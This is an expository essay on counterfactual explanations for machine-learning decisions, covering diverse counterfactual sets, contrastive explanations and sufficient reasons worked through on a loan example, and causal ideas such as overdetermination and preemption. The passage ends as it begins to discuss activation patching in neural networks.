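# Why One Counterfactual Explanation Is Not Enough: Diverse Sets of Counterfactuals, Interacting Causes and Model Repair

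## What a counterfactual explanation is and when it is enough to act on

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to reach another decision. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make such models understandable to people, use these explanations for loan and hiring decisions, medical risk scores and image classifiers. They call the changed input the counterfactual and the unchanged input the factual.

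*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example. A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the bank's model works, and the bank does not have to disclose that.

Suppose the bank's model approves anyone who earns at least £45,000, anyone who earns at least £25,000 and owes no more than £5,000, and anyone who lives in one of a few favoured postcodes. The applicant owes £8,000 and lives elsewhere. Paying off £3,000 would have been enough, but an applicant who hears only about income can't know that. The bank's developer is worse off, because the postcode rule is a flaw the developer would want to remove, and a sentence about income gives no hint of it. The sentence also doesn't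 show that the effect of paying off debt depends on income. Someone earning £20,000 could clear every debt and still not get the loan.

### The search for the nearest changed input

Most methods find a counterfactual by solving a search problem. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of this search for a model f with two possible decisions. The search returns the input x′ with the lowest penalty among all those for which f(x′) differs from f(x). The penalty is usually the distance between x′ and the factual input x, so the search ends just across the decision boundary, where the model's decision changes. For the loan applicant, with debts and address held fixed, that boundary lies at an income of £45,000.

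Wachter and colleagues write the search as a single formula:

arg min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the applicant wants, and the model's weights stay fixed. The squared term is large when the model's output is far from y′. The distance term d keeps x′ close to the factual. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

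For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, measures how far the values of that feature typically lie from their median in the data. A change in a feature that varies widely between people thus costs little. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features untouched, and a person can take in a counterfactual more easily when it changes only one or two things.

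The choice of distance measure determines which counterfactual the applicant sees. In pounds, repaying £3,000 of debt is a smaller change than earning £15,000 more. But suppose we divide each change by the median absolute deviation of its feature, which is £10,000 for income and £1,500 for debt. The rise in income then has a distance of 1.5 and the repayment a distance of 2, so the search returns the rise in income.

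Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. When they used an unweighted squared distance and held race to one of its two permitted values, the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. When they used the weighted distance above, the grade averages did not change and the exam scores changed by plausible amounts.

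A grade average of −1.6 lies off the data manifold, the set of inputs that look like real data. With images, almost every possible arrangement of pixels is noise, and only a tiny fraction could pass for a photograph. A search that is not restricted to the manifold can flip an image classifier's decision with a change too faint for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding such "adversarial perturbations" is mathematically the same task as finding a counterfactual. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, therefore require x′ to lie on the data manifold and define d as distance along it. They add that this does not remove the problem entirely, since a classifier can have local quirks on the manifold as well.

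### Why Wachter and colleagues wanted several

In their 2017 paper, Wachter and colleagues recommended offering "multiple diverse counterfactual explanations", although the paper is often remembered for the nearest counterfactual. The nearest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter, when a slightly larger change to something else would be feasible. The choice of set would depend on the person's capabilities, which features can change at all, and legal duties of disclosure. Wachter and colleagues argued for this approach but did not test it on users.

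Laugel and colleagues make the same recommendation based on how the search is designed. A good counterfactual should be close, change few features, look realistic and suit the person who receives it, but these criteria conflict. Designers of a method that returns only one counterfactual have to choose a trade-off in advance, usually without knowing what the person needs, and they rarely justify their choice.

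To obtain a set of counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the different solutions it reaches, but this does not guarantee that the solutions differ in any way that matters. For example, incomes of £45,000, £45,010 and £45,020 are three counterfactuals that give essentially the same information. *DCFO* (2025), which presents a method for explaining why a data point counts as an outlier, raises this problem. Its method divides the space of inputs into regions and accepts a new counterfactual only from a region that has not yet supplied one. Diversity here means how much the counterfactuals for one input differ from one another in what they change.

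### Where the demand for sufficiency comes from

The idea that one explanation may not be enough predates counterfactual explanations and goes back to expert systems, programs that reason with rules and facts taken from human specialists. Paris's final project report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, criticised conventional systems for giving "one-shot" explanations, with no alternative to offer if the user did not understand. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed nine requirements, which did not yet include sufficiency. The first was fidelity, meaning that the explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, and two others called for alternative explanations when an initial explanation failed.

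In 1993, Swartout and Moore listed five criteria for explanations: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, low construction overhead (explanations should not add much work to building the system) and efficiency when the program runs. Bender and colleagues start from this list and apply the first three criteria to counterfactuals for images. Fidelity requires a plausible change to which the model responds strongly, so that the counterfactual reflects the model's general behaviour and not a quirk of its weights. Understandability requires that only a few meaningful features change.

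They take sufficiency to mean that an explanation provides enough information to act on. To promote it, they propose generating a diverse set of counterfactuals for each input, which together show the "multiple, potentially interdependent factors" behind the decision. Factors are interdependent when the effect of one depends on the values of others, as with income and debt at the bank. The word has a separate technical use in the phrase "sufficient reason", which means a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision as long as they stay fixed. An explanation can give a sufficient reason without giving a person enough information to act on.

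The work on expert systems used the same vocabulary for a different problem. Moore and Paris wanted alternative explanations for a user who had failed to understand. The loan applicant understands the sentence about income but needs more facts about the model.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods for neural networks, uses the word differently. It treats "faithfulness/sufficiency" as a single requirement: the explanation should represent the model's local decision structure reliably and comprehensively. A program can test for that, without considering what the explanation is for, by deleting the pixels that the explanation marks as important and recording how fast the model's output collapses. Bender and colleagues instead include the user's purpose in the definition, so the same set of counterfactuals can be sufficient for one purpose but not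 another.

### How much is enough depends on the aim

Wachter and colleagues wrote for the person who receives the decision and named three aims: to understand it, to contest it and to get a different one in future. Developers have a further aim, to repair the model. To judge how much information is enough, we can group these aims as contesting or changing a decision, understanding the model, and repairing it.

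Changing a future decision requires the least explanation, because one route that the person can take is enough. An applicant who has £3,000 in savings, for example, needs only the counterfactual about debt. A set is useful because the bank does not know which route each applicant can take.

Contesting a past decision is harder. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) count information as enough if it shows a serious possibility of error that warrants a review. The relevant features are then those the decision-maker had no right to use, such as race or sex. These are useless as advice because people cannot change them at will. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve as both advice and grounds for contesting a decision.

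They also show how checking combinations of features multiplies the work. A model might reject a job applicant who is neither white nor a man, and still reject them if they were white but not a man, or a man but not white, yet offer them an interview if they were a white man. Checking each feature separately would miss this discrimination. The number of counterfactuals to check grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature has two values, there are three counterfactuals to check for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

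A single counterfactual that changes only race proves that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged proves nothing about whether race mattered, because it describes only some of the factors on which the decision depends. In the law school example, the same network produced all five predictions, yet the counterfactuals changed race to white for both black students and left race unchanged for the three white students. An employer that selects which counterfactuals to hand over can therefore hide a dependence on race by choosing ones that leave race unchanged. For this reason, Huang and Grote want applicants to be able to query the model themselves a limited number of times, with a case worker to help them choose the queries.

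Understanding the model means knowing which factors count and how they combine, and even a varied set of counterfactuals for one person may not show this. The rejected loan applicant could receive three counterfactuals, about income, debt and postcode, and still not learn that reducing debt leads to approval only if income is at least £25,000. That limit shows up in other people's counterfactuals. For instance, an approved applicant with an income of £26,000 and small debts would lose the loan if their income fell by a little over £1,000.

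Model repair involves two more terms, shortcut and invariance. A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it correlates with the right answer in the training data, even though it doesn't determine that answer. Bender and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into blond and not blond. Darkening the hair changes its decision, as it should, but so does adding a beard, presumably because few of the bearded people in the training photographs were blond. The classifier lacks an invariance, since its decision should stay the same when a beard is added but doesn't. Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

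A developer who sees only the counterfactual with darker hair will conclude that the model works. Whether the developer finds the flaw then depends on which of the two changes is nearer under the chosen distance. A model may also have several shortcuts, and removing one leaves the others in place. Bender and colleagues therefore call a detailed account of the many local effects "crucial" for improving a model using explanations. Because this claim is about what happens when people try to repair models, it needs support from repair experiments.

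### A causal claim about the model

A counterfactual is a narrow causal statement that anyone with access to the model can test by changing the input, holding everything else fixed and checking that the output changes. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about what a person believes. Someone may trust an acquaintance because the acquaintance is a Capricorn, and would not otherwise. This correctly explains the person's trust, but gives no reason to think that star signs make anyone trustworthy.

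The same holds for their medical example, a network that scores women's risk of diabetes. For one woman, the counterfactual was that her score would have been 0.51 if her serum insulin level two hours into the test had been 154.3. This describes how the network would have scored her, but whether bringing her insulin to that level would change her risk of diabetes is a medical question that the network's response does not settle.

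A counterfactual explanation can mislead someone planning what to do next, because the search behind it changes features one by one as if they were independent. In life, a higher income also tends to raise savings, and a change that is small by the algorithm's measure may be impossible to make. Huang and Grote cite 2021 work by Karimi and colleagues, who argue that a counterfactual gives the required end state but not how to reach it. Karimi and colleagues recommend using a causal model of the person's circumstances to find the intervention that takes the least effort.

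Wachter and colleagues left causal models out on purpose because they considered accurate ones very hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. They also wanted counterfactuals to help people spot mistakes in the data held about them, and independence is a sensible assumption for that use. Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals are good at this. If a bank's file contains the wrong debt-to-income ratio, a counterfactual exposes the mistake only when it happens to concern that ratio. Asking the applicant to confirm the record is simpler and would catch the mistake every time.

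Counterfactual explanations describe only the model, but this is less of a limitation for a developer, who is studying the model itself. If adding a beard changes the predicted hair colour, the classifier has learned something it should not have, however beards and hair colour are related in real people. But judging that a beard is irrelevant requires knowledge of the world. Darkening the hair and adding a beard change the prediction equally well, so someone has to decide which change exposes a fault.

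## Logical proofs: what one counterfactual leaves open

A developer has to see a change before judging whether it exposes a fault. If a model is small enough to write out in full, we can work out exactly which changes exist and how much we can learn about the others from seeing one.

The bank's model becomes that small if we leave out its rule about incomes of £45,000 and give each remaining factor two values. Let x₁ = 1 if the applicant earns at least £25,000, x₂ = 1 if the applicant owes no more than £5,000, and x₃ = 1 if the applicant lives in a favoured postcode. The bank approves the loan when

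f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃

equals 1, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same function as their running example, without the bank. It has eight possible inputs:

| Income (x₁) | Debts (x₂) | Postcode (x₃) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
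| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The applicant who earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and lives elsewhere is the input (1,0,0).

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, separate two questions about a decision. "Why this decision?" calls for feature values that guarantee it. "Why not another decision?" calls for features whose change can alter it. Let v be the factual input and c the model's decision on it. A set A of features is a sufficient reason if

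f(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on all features in A,

and no proper subset of A has this property. A set B of features is a contrastive explanation if

f(x) ≠ c for at least one input x that agrees with v on all features outside B,

and no proper subset of B has this property. Papers in the field abbreviate the two terms to AXp (for "abductive explanation", another name for a sufficient reason) and CXp.

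For the applicant at (1,0,0), the only sufficient reason is {2,3}. The bank refuses the loan at any income as long as the debts stay too high and the postcode stays unfavoured. The two contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}, because either lower debts or a favoured postcode would secure the loan.

The features that a counterfactual changes always include a contrastive explanation. If none of the changes is superfluous, those features are exactly one contrastive explanation. The question is what someone can infer from that explanation without knowing the others.

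### Each list determines the other

Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the complete list of contrastive explanations determines the complete list of sufficient reasons, and vice versa. Each sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them but would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. Each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons.

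The proof uses only the definitions. Suppose a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive explanation. Changing the features in the contrastive explanation could then alter the decision without changing any feature in the sufficient reason, so it would not be a sufficient reason. Conversely, suppose a set of features shares a feature with every contrastive explanation but does not guarantee the decision. Then some input matches the factual on the whole set but gets a different decision. The features on which the two inputs differ are all outside the set and include a contrastive explanation, which contradicts the assumption.

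Ignatiev and colleagues instead used Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. They combined the input's feature values with the claim that the model makes a different decision, which produces a contradiction. A minimal group of feature values that still contradicts the claim is a sufficient reason, and a minimal group that must be removed to resolve the contradiction is a contrastive explanation. This let them reuse existing algorithms for finding contradictions in sets of formulas.

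Three applicants illustrate the theorem. At (1,0,0), the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}. A set that shares a feature with each must contain both, which gives {2,3} again. Changing either debts or postcode alone would reverse the refusal, so both must stay fixed to guarantee it.

The person at (0,0,0) earns £20,000, has the same debts and lives elsewhere. A favoured postcode alone would be enough to change the outcome. Otherwise income and debts must both change, so the contrastive explanations are {3} and {1,2}. A hitting set must contain the postcode and one of the other two features, so the sufficient reasons are {1,3} and {2,3}.

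At (1,1,1) the bank approves the loan, and no single change reverses that. The contrastive explanations are {1,3} and {2,3}. The postcode appears in both, so {3} is a sufficient reason by itself, and {1,2} is another. This is overdetermination, a well-known problem for theories of causation. A developer who suspects the postcode rule and tests it by changing only this applicant's postcode will see no effect.

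The theorem holds when any other decision counts as a change, but not when someone asks how to reach one particular decision out of several. To find the changes that lead to a particular class c₃, Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, analyse why the input is not in c₃. This reduces the problem back to two classes, c₃ and not c₃.

### Counting what the applicant learns

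A table with eight rows allows 2⁸ = 256 models. Suppose the applicant at (1,0,0) knows the loan was refused and is given one counterfactual, that it would have been approved if debts had been lower. These two facts fix the rows (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible models.

The applicant can infer that the debts are part of every sufficient reason for the refusal because, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out, a feature that is a contrastive explanation by itself belongs to every sufficient reason. That still leaves five possibilities. The only sufficient reason could be {2}, {1,2}, {2,3} or {1,2,3}, or there could be two, {1,2} and {2,3}.

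A second counterfactual, about the postcode, fixes a third row and leaves 32 possible models. The sufficient reason is now either {2,3} or {1,2,3}, so the applicant can't tell whether their income also counted. To settle that, they need to know that the list of counterfactuals is complete. If {2} and {3} are the only contrastive explanations, changing income alone does not help, so (0,0,0) must be a refusal. This fixes a fourth row and leaves 16 models, and in all of them {2,3} is the only sufficient reason for this decision. A search that returns two varied counterfactuals without ruling out others does not establish that the list is complete.

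The 16 models still disagree about four kinds of applicant, so the complete list for (1,0,0) establishes the reasons for that decision but doesn't determine the whole model. In half of the models, for example, someone with a low income, small debts and no favoured postcode gets the loan, so the list doesn't show that small debts help only people who earn enough.

Other applicants reveal different amounts:

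| Input | Decision | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons | Rows fixed by the complete list | Models left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {2}, {3} | {2,3} | 4 | 16 |
| (0,0,0) | refuse | {3}, {1,2} | {1,3}, {2,3} | 5 | 8 |
| (1,1,1) | approve | {1,3}, {2,3} | {3}, {1,2} | 7 | 2 |

The complete list for the approved applicant reveals the most about the model, because many changes to that input don't change the decision and the list rules out each of them. Only the decision for (0,0,0) remains unknown, and the complete list for (1,0,0) determines it, so the two lists together determine the entire model.

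### How long the lists are and what they cost

Real models have longer lists of explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation for thousands of inputs to tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The inputs came from six datasets, including records of loans, criminal reoffending and spam. The average number of contrastive explanations per input ranged from 2 on a set of loan data to 67 on the German credit dataset, so a German credit applicant who receives one counterfactual typically sees one of dozens. Finding both complete lists took 17 seconds per input on the German credit dataset and under 3 seconds on the others.

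In the same paper, such a list exposed a shortcut. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to tell real handwritten digits from fakes made by an image generator. For an image of a real 6, they mapped every pixel that was a contrastive explanation by itself, and many lay at the edge of the picture, where no part of a digit should be. The generator tends to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. One counterfactual would have shown only a single odd pixel and not where such pixels cluster. Ignatiev and colleagues discuss only a few images this closely, so the case does not show how often lists reveal shortcuts.

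The contrastive explanations for a single decision tree are easy to find. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, list the conditions that the input fails on the path to each leaf with the other decision, then discard any set of failed conditions that contains another. Suppose the bank's tree tests postcode, then income, then debts, and has two leaves for approval. The applicant at (1,0,0) fails only the postcode condition on the path to one and only the debt condition on the path to the other, so the explanations are {3} and {2}. Darwiche and Ji showed that there cannot be more explanations than leaves with a different decision.

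Sufficient reasons can far outnumber contrastive explanations. Audemard and colleagues found one image of a handwritten digit for which a decision tree had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Two that they display differ in many pixels, and they conclude that deriving only one is "not informative enough". On trees that distinguish 4s from 9s, the median image had about 7.4 million sufficient reasons but only 61 contrastive explanations. By the duality theorem, the 61 sets contain the same information as the 7.4 million, so contrastive explanations are more practical when a developer can choose between the two.

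To condense the longer list, Audemard and colleagues compute the share of sufficient reasons in which each feature appears and display the result as a heat map. The heat map doesn't show which features appear together. At (1,1,1) the sufficient reasons are {3} and {1,2}, so each feature appears in half of them. A bank that approved anyone with enough income, and anyone with both small debts and a favoured postcode, would have the sufficient reasons {1} and {2,3}. Its heat map would be the same, even though a favoured postcode alone would not be enough for approval.

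Explanations are easier to compute for decision trees than for neural networks, according to the review of known results in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). Finding the smallest contrastive explanation takes polynomial time in a decision tree, meaning that the work grows only as a power of the tree's size. In a neural network the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can avoid enormous running times in the worst case. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a tree and belongs to a still harder class for neural networks. These are worst-case results, and a particular model may be much easier to explain. But they make it unlikely that anyone will produce complete lists of explanations for large image classifiers, so methods for such models have to settle for a selection.

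Bassan and colleagues also prove that explanations of a model's average behaviour over a dataset can be much easier to compute than explanations of a single decision. Even for a neural network, a program can find in polynomial time a minimal set of features that accounts for a given share of the model's decisions. The same task for one decision is NP-hard. An explanation of average behaviour does not help the loan applicant, who needs the reasons for a particular refusal.

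### Changes that can work and changes that must

A contrastive explanation lists the features to change but not their new values. Darwiche and Ji give the example of a university that rejects an applicant with a low score on the SAT (an admissions test), a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. Grade average and essay together form a contrastive explanation because the applicant would be admitted with a high average and a passed essay. With a low average and a passed essay, however, the applicant would still be rejected. If every feature has only two values, the new values are clear because each feature can change in only one way.

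Even when features have two values, a counterfactual leaves another gap, because it describes one point in the space of inputs and doesn't show which of the unchanged features have to stay as they are. The counterfactual for (1,0,0) that lowers the debts is correct for an applicant who earns £30,000. But if the applicant pays off £3,000 and loses some income before reapplying, the bank will refuse again.

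Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva compare two ways of giving a guarantee. One comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who held that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds in which A holds. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs, and the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. A closest-world counterfactual lists all the nearest inputs that receive another decision and joins them with "or". For the input (1,0,0), it is x₂ ∨ x₃, meaning the bank would approve if the debts were small or the postcode favoured.

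Such a list is complete only for counterfactuals at the smallest distance. At (0,0,0), changing only the postcode gives the nearest approved input, so the closest-world counterfactual leaves out the option of changing income and debts together. Even a complete set of nearest counterfactuals can therefore omit a pair of interdependent factors.

Ignatiev and colleagues' own proposal in 2026 is the conjunctive counterfactual. It consists of the features to change, a changed input that serves as a witness, and a support, which is a set of features that must keep their values. Any other feature may take any value without affecting the new decision. At (1,0,0) there are two:

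- Change the debts and keep the income at £25,000 or more. The bank then approves, wherever the applicant lives.
- Change the postcode. The support is empty, so the bank approves whatever the income and debts.

The applicant now learns that the effect of paying off debt depends on income, which the plain counterfactual did not show. The developer learns that a favoured postcode overrides everything else.

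The algorithm uses both kinds of explanation. It starts by allowing every feature to change, then restores the features to their original values one at a time, keeping each restoration if some input still gets a different decision. This produces a contrastive explanation and a witness, such as {2} and (1,1,0). The algorithm then goes through the other features and releases each one that the new decision does not need. It can release the postcode because (1,1,1) is also an approval, but not income, because (0,1,0) is a refusal. Income is therefore the support. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of features, though a single check can be slow for a complicated model.

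Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sets of features changed by conjunctive counterfactuals are exactly the contrastive explanations. A program that lists the contrastive explanations therefore produces conjunctive counterfactuals that each change a different set of features, which makes them diverse without any measure of distance.

They tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. On tree ensembles, it produced a conjunctive counterfactual for every prediction, taking 2.1 seconds on average. The closest-world method exceeded its five-minute limit in 428 cases. When it finished, it had to list 118 nearest inputs on average and 17,697 in the worst case. The conjunctive counterfactuals changed two features on average and needed eight more as support, and 58% of all features were free to vary.

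The guarantees were narrower for small neural networks. The average support contained about 21 features, and only 17% of features were free. In 22% of cases the guarantee covered nothing beyond the witness, although choosing a better witness reduced this to 12%. The networks had at most 1,121 adjustable parameters, so the test provides little evidence about networks of practical size.

Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their method with programs that return a changed input without a guarantee. One was DiCE, which uses heuristic search and can produce diverse sets, though here it supplied only one counterfactual per prediction. The conjunctive counterfactual changed no more features than DiCE's in 87% of cases on tree ensembles and 80% on neural networks. The researchers also computed a sufficient reason for each of DiCE's counterfactuals. On tree ensembles, 23% of these reasons omitted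 a feature that DiCE had changed, which means that at least one of its changes was unnecessary for the new decision.

An implementation of the search by Wachter and colleagues did worse by this measure. It changed an average of 21 features on the tree ensembles, and nearly every counterfactual contained an unnecessary change. The count includes even tiny shifts in value, which their distance function hardly penalises.

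The experiment shows that producing one explanation per prediction with guarantees is computationally feasible for models of this size. It does not measure how much computation a full set would take or whether a full set helps anyone understand the model better.

### Properties that no explainer can combine

Conjunctive counterfactuals obtain their guarantee by mentioning features that do not change. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that something of this kind is unavoidable. They define nine properties, or axioms, that someone might want from an explainer, meaning any procedure that takes a model and an input and returns explanations. Three of them are:

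- Success: the explainer returns at least one explanation for every input.
- Novelty: an explanation contains only values that differ from those of the factual.
- Strong Validity: every input that contains the values in the explanation receives a different decision from the factual.

No explainer satisfies all three. For example, if the bank abolishes the postcode rule and approves only people with enough income and small debts, then small debts are the only new value that helps an applicant with enough income and large debts. But small debts alone don't guarantee approval, because the bank refuses people who have small debts and a low income. Any guarantee has to mention the applicant's present income, which violates Novelty.

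Amgoud and Cooper find seven such incompatible combinations. They also show that the axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation, and that almost all existing methods produce the same type. They call it a credulous sufficient reason, though it is not a sufficient reason in the sense defined above. It consists of new values that change the decision for this input but may not change it for another. In their example, a model chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it chooses the cinema if the friend likes reading and the mountains if the friend likes skiing. On a mild day, it chooses the cinema even if the friend likes skiing.

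Every method that looks for the nearest counterfactual belongs to this type, whichever distance it uses. A better distance measure can make the suggested change easier or more realistic, but the suggestion still isn't a general guarantee.

Another type of counterfactual removes a value without naming a replacement. For example, "If it had not been hot, the model would not have chosen the beach" covers every other temperature. Amgoud and Cooper think this type suits people best because it is short, though they base this on earlier cognitive science, not on a test of their own. But such a counterfactual may not exist. For the friend who likes reading on a freezing day, there is no set of values whose removal always changes the decision.

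Guarantees are also harder to check. A program can confirm that a suggested change flips one decision by running the model once, but to confirm that certain values always lead to a different decision, it has to rule out every exception. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this second check is co-NP-complete for models written as logical formulas, which makes it as hard as proving that an arbitrary formula has no solution.

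### Scores for incomplete lists

A strict guarantee fails if a single conceivable input breaks it, even one that would never occur. In 2021 Watson, Gultchin and colleagues proposed graded scores instead, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. They call any condition on the input a factor, for instance "the debts are small". For a factor c and a decision y, with inputs z drawn from a chosen distribution, the scores are

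probability of sufficiency = P(f(z) = y | c holds for z)

probability of necessity = P(c holds for z | f(z) = y)

Sufficiency is the share of inputs with the factor that receive the decision, and necessity is the share of inputs with the decision that have the factor. The same formulas apply to a set of factors if we count an input as having the set whenever it has at least one of the factors.

Suppose all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common. Small debts have a sufficiency of 3/4 for approval, because the model refuses one of the four kinds of applicant with small debts. A favoured postcode has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 4/5, because four of the five approved kinds live in one. Enough income combined with small debts also has a sufficiency of 1, but a necessity of only 2/5. Together, the favoured postcode and the combination of income and small debts have a necessity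 of 1, because they account for every approval. A developer can therefore use the necessity of a set to measure how much of the model's behaviour a list of explanations still leaves out.

Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, sorts the possible factors by the user's preferences, for example from easy changes to hard ones. It keeps each factor whose sufficiency reaches a threshold, unless a preferable factor has already passed. It then reports the necessity of the whole set. A higher threshold gives more reliable factors but fewer of them, so the set covers less.

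LENS counts two explanations as different only if they involve different features. DiCE might report that a person would have received a different decision if they had been 91 and retired, or if they had been 44 and a teacher. Both explanations involve age and occupation, so LENS reports that pair of features once, with the smallest change that works. Watson and colleagues compared the two programs on 50 people from a census dataset. LENS found smaller changes for most of them, and DiCE found no minimal option that LENS had missed.

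That advantage comes from checking every combination of features, which is impossible for raw images or long texts. In their test on spam, Watson and colleagues reduced each email to ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. They see this restriction as a benefit, because people cannot take in explanations with many factors. This is a good argument when the explanation is for the person receiving the decision, but it is weaker for a developer, who can search a long list with a program and may find the flaw in an entry that a short list would omit.

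Fixing one more feature can never break a strict guarantee, but it can lower a probability. If we fix nothing, the bank refuses three of the eight kinds of applicant. If we fix income at the value held by the refused applicant (1,0,0), the bank refuses only one of the four remaining kinds. A program therefore can't find a minimal set just by dropping features one at a time until the probability falls too low. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding a minimal set with probabilities is NP-hard even for decision trees.

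The scores also depend on who applies. Suppose that half of all applicants earn enough, half have small debts, and one in a hundred lives in a favoured postcode, all independently of each other. The combination of enough income and small debts now has a necessity of 97% for approval. A developer who accepts it as a nearly complete explanation will miss the postcode rule, which still decides the outcome for three-quarters of applicants from those postcodes.

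## Causal analysis: joint, redundant and backup causes

When an applicant's approval is overdetermined, a developer who changes only the postcode can miss the bank's postcode rule. Philosophers have discussed such cases for decades, and researchers who study the internals of neural networks encounter them too.

### Where the but-for test fails

The developer is applying the but-for test, which counts C as a cause of E if E would not have happened but for C. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) built a theory of causation on this idea. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) states the test for models made of variables and equations, where a variable X is a cause of an outcome if the outcome occurs and giving X some other value would prevent it. A counterfactual that changes a single feature is therefore a but-for test of that feature.

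If a factor passes the counterfactual test, there is little reason to doubt that it contributed, but some causes fail the test. Suppose Jane and Julie each give Bob half a lethal dose of poison, and he dies. This is joint causation. Bob would have lived if either half had been missing, so the test correctly identifies both as causes. If each gives him a full dose instead, his death is overdetermined. Removing one dose wouldn't save him, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

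Preemption involves a backup cause, which acts only when the first cause is absent. For example, Suzy and Billy each aim a rock at the same bottle, which breaks when Suzy's rock hits it just before Billy's would have. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw was not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle. Lewis also counted C as a cause of E when a chain of dependences leads from C to E, but doubts about preemption later led to a fairly radical revision of the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

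At the bank, enough income and small debts are joint causes of approval for someone without a favoured postcode. For someone who has all three, the approval may be either overdetermined or a case of preemption. If the bank's program checks the postcode first, and checks income and debts only when the postcode is not favoured, the postcode preempts the other rule. If the program always checks both rules, the approval is overdetermined. The two versions make the same decisions, so the developer cannot tell them apart with any set of counterfactual inputs, however varied, and would have to inspect the program itself.

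### Holding other variables fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing it to hold other variables fixed. In Halpern's latest version, as Dyrkolbotn sets it out, a set X of variables is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

- AC1: The outcome actually occurs.
- AC2: The outcome would not occur if the variables in X had certain other values while some set W of variables kept their actual values.
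- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Earlier versions also allowed the variables in W to take some values that they did not actually have.

In the bottle example, Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whatever he does. When Jane and Julie each give a full dose, removing both doses saves Bob but removing only one does not, so the pair is a cause and each dose is part of it.

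Under the definition, if a model's input features do not affect one another, the causes of a decision are exactly its contrastive explanations. For the applicant with all three advantages, the developer therefore has to change the postcode together with another feature to see that the postcode matters, and needs the whole list of explanations to find every cause.

The result also depends on which alternative values we consider. Suppose Jane gives half a dose and Julie a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, changing Julie's dose alone would save Bob, so Jane's dose is not part of any cause. But if Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob would survive only if both doses changed, so Jane's becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's contribution should not depend on what Julie could have done instead. A search for counterfactuals also depends on the alternatives it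 considers. If a bank assumes that our applicant can't reduce a debt of £8,000 below £6,000, the search will no longer report debt as a reason for the refusal.

### Redundant parts of neural networks

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these ideas to research on the components inside neural networks, such as single neurons. A common method, activation patching, is a but-for test of a component. A researcher runs a language model on "The manager", which calls for "is", and on "The managers", which calls for "are". The researcher then repeats the first run with one component's activation (its output) copied from the second, and measures how much the model's preference for "is" falls.

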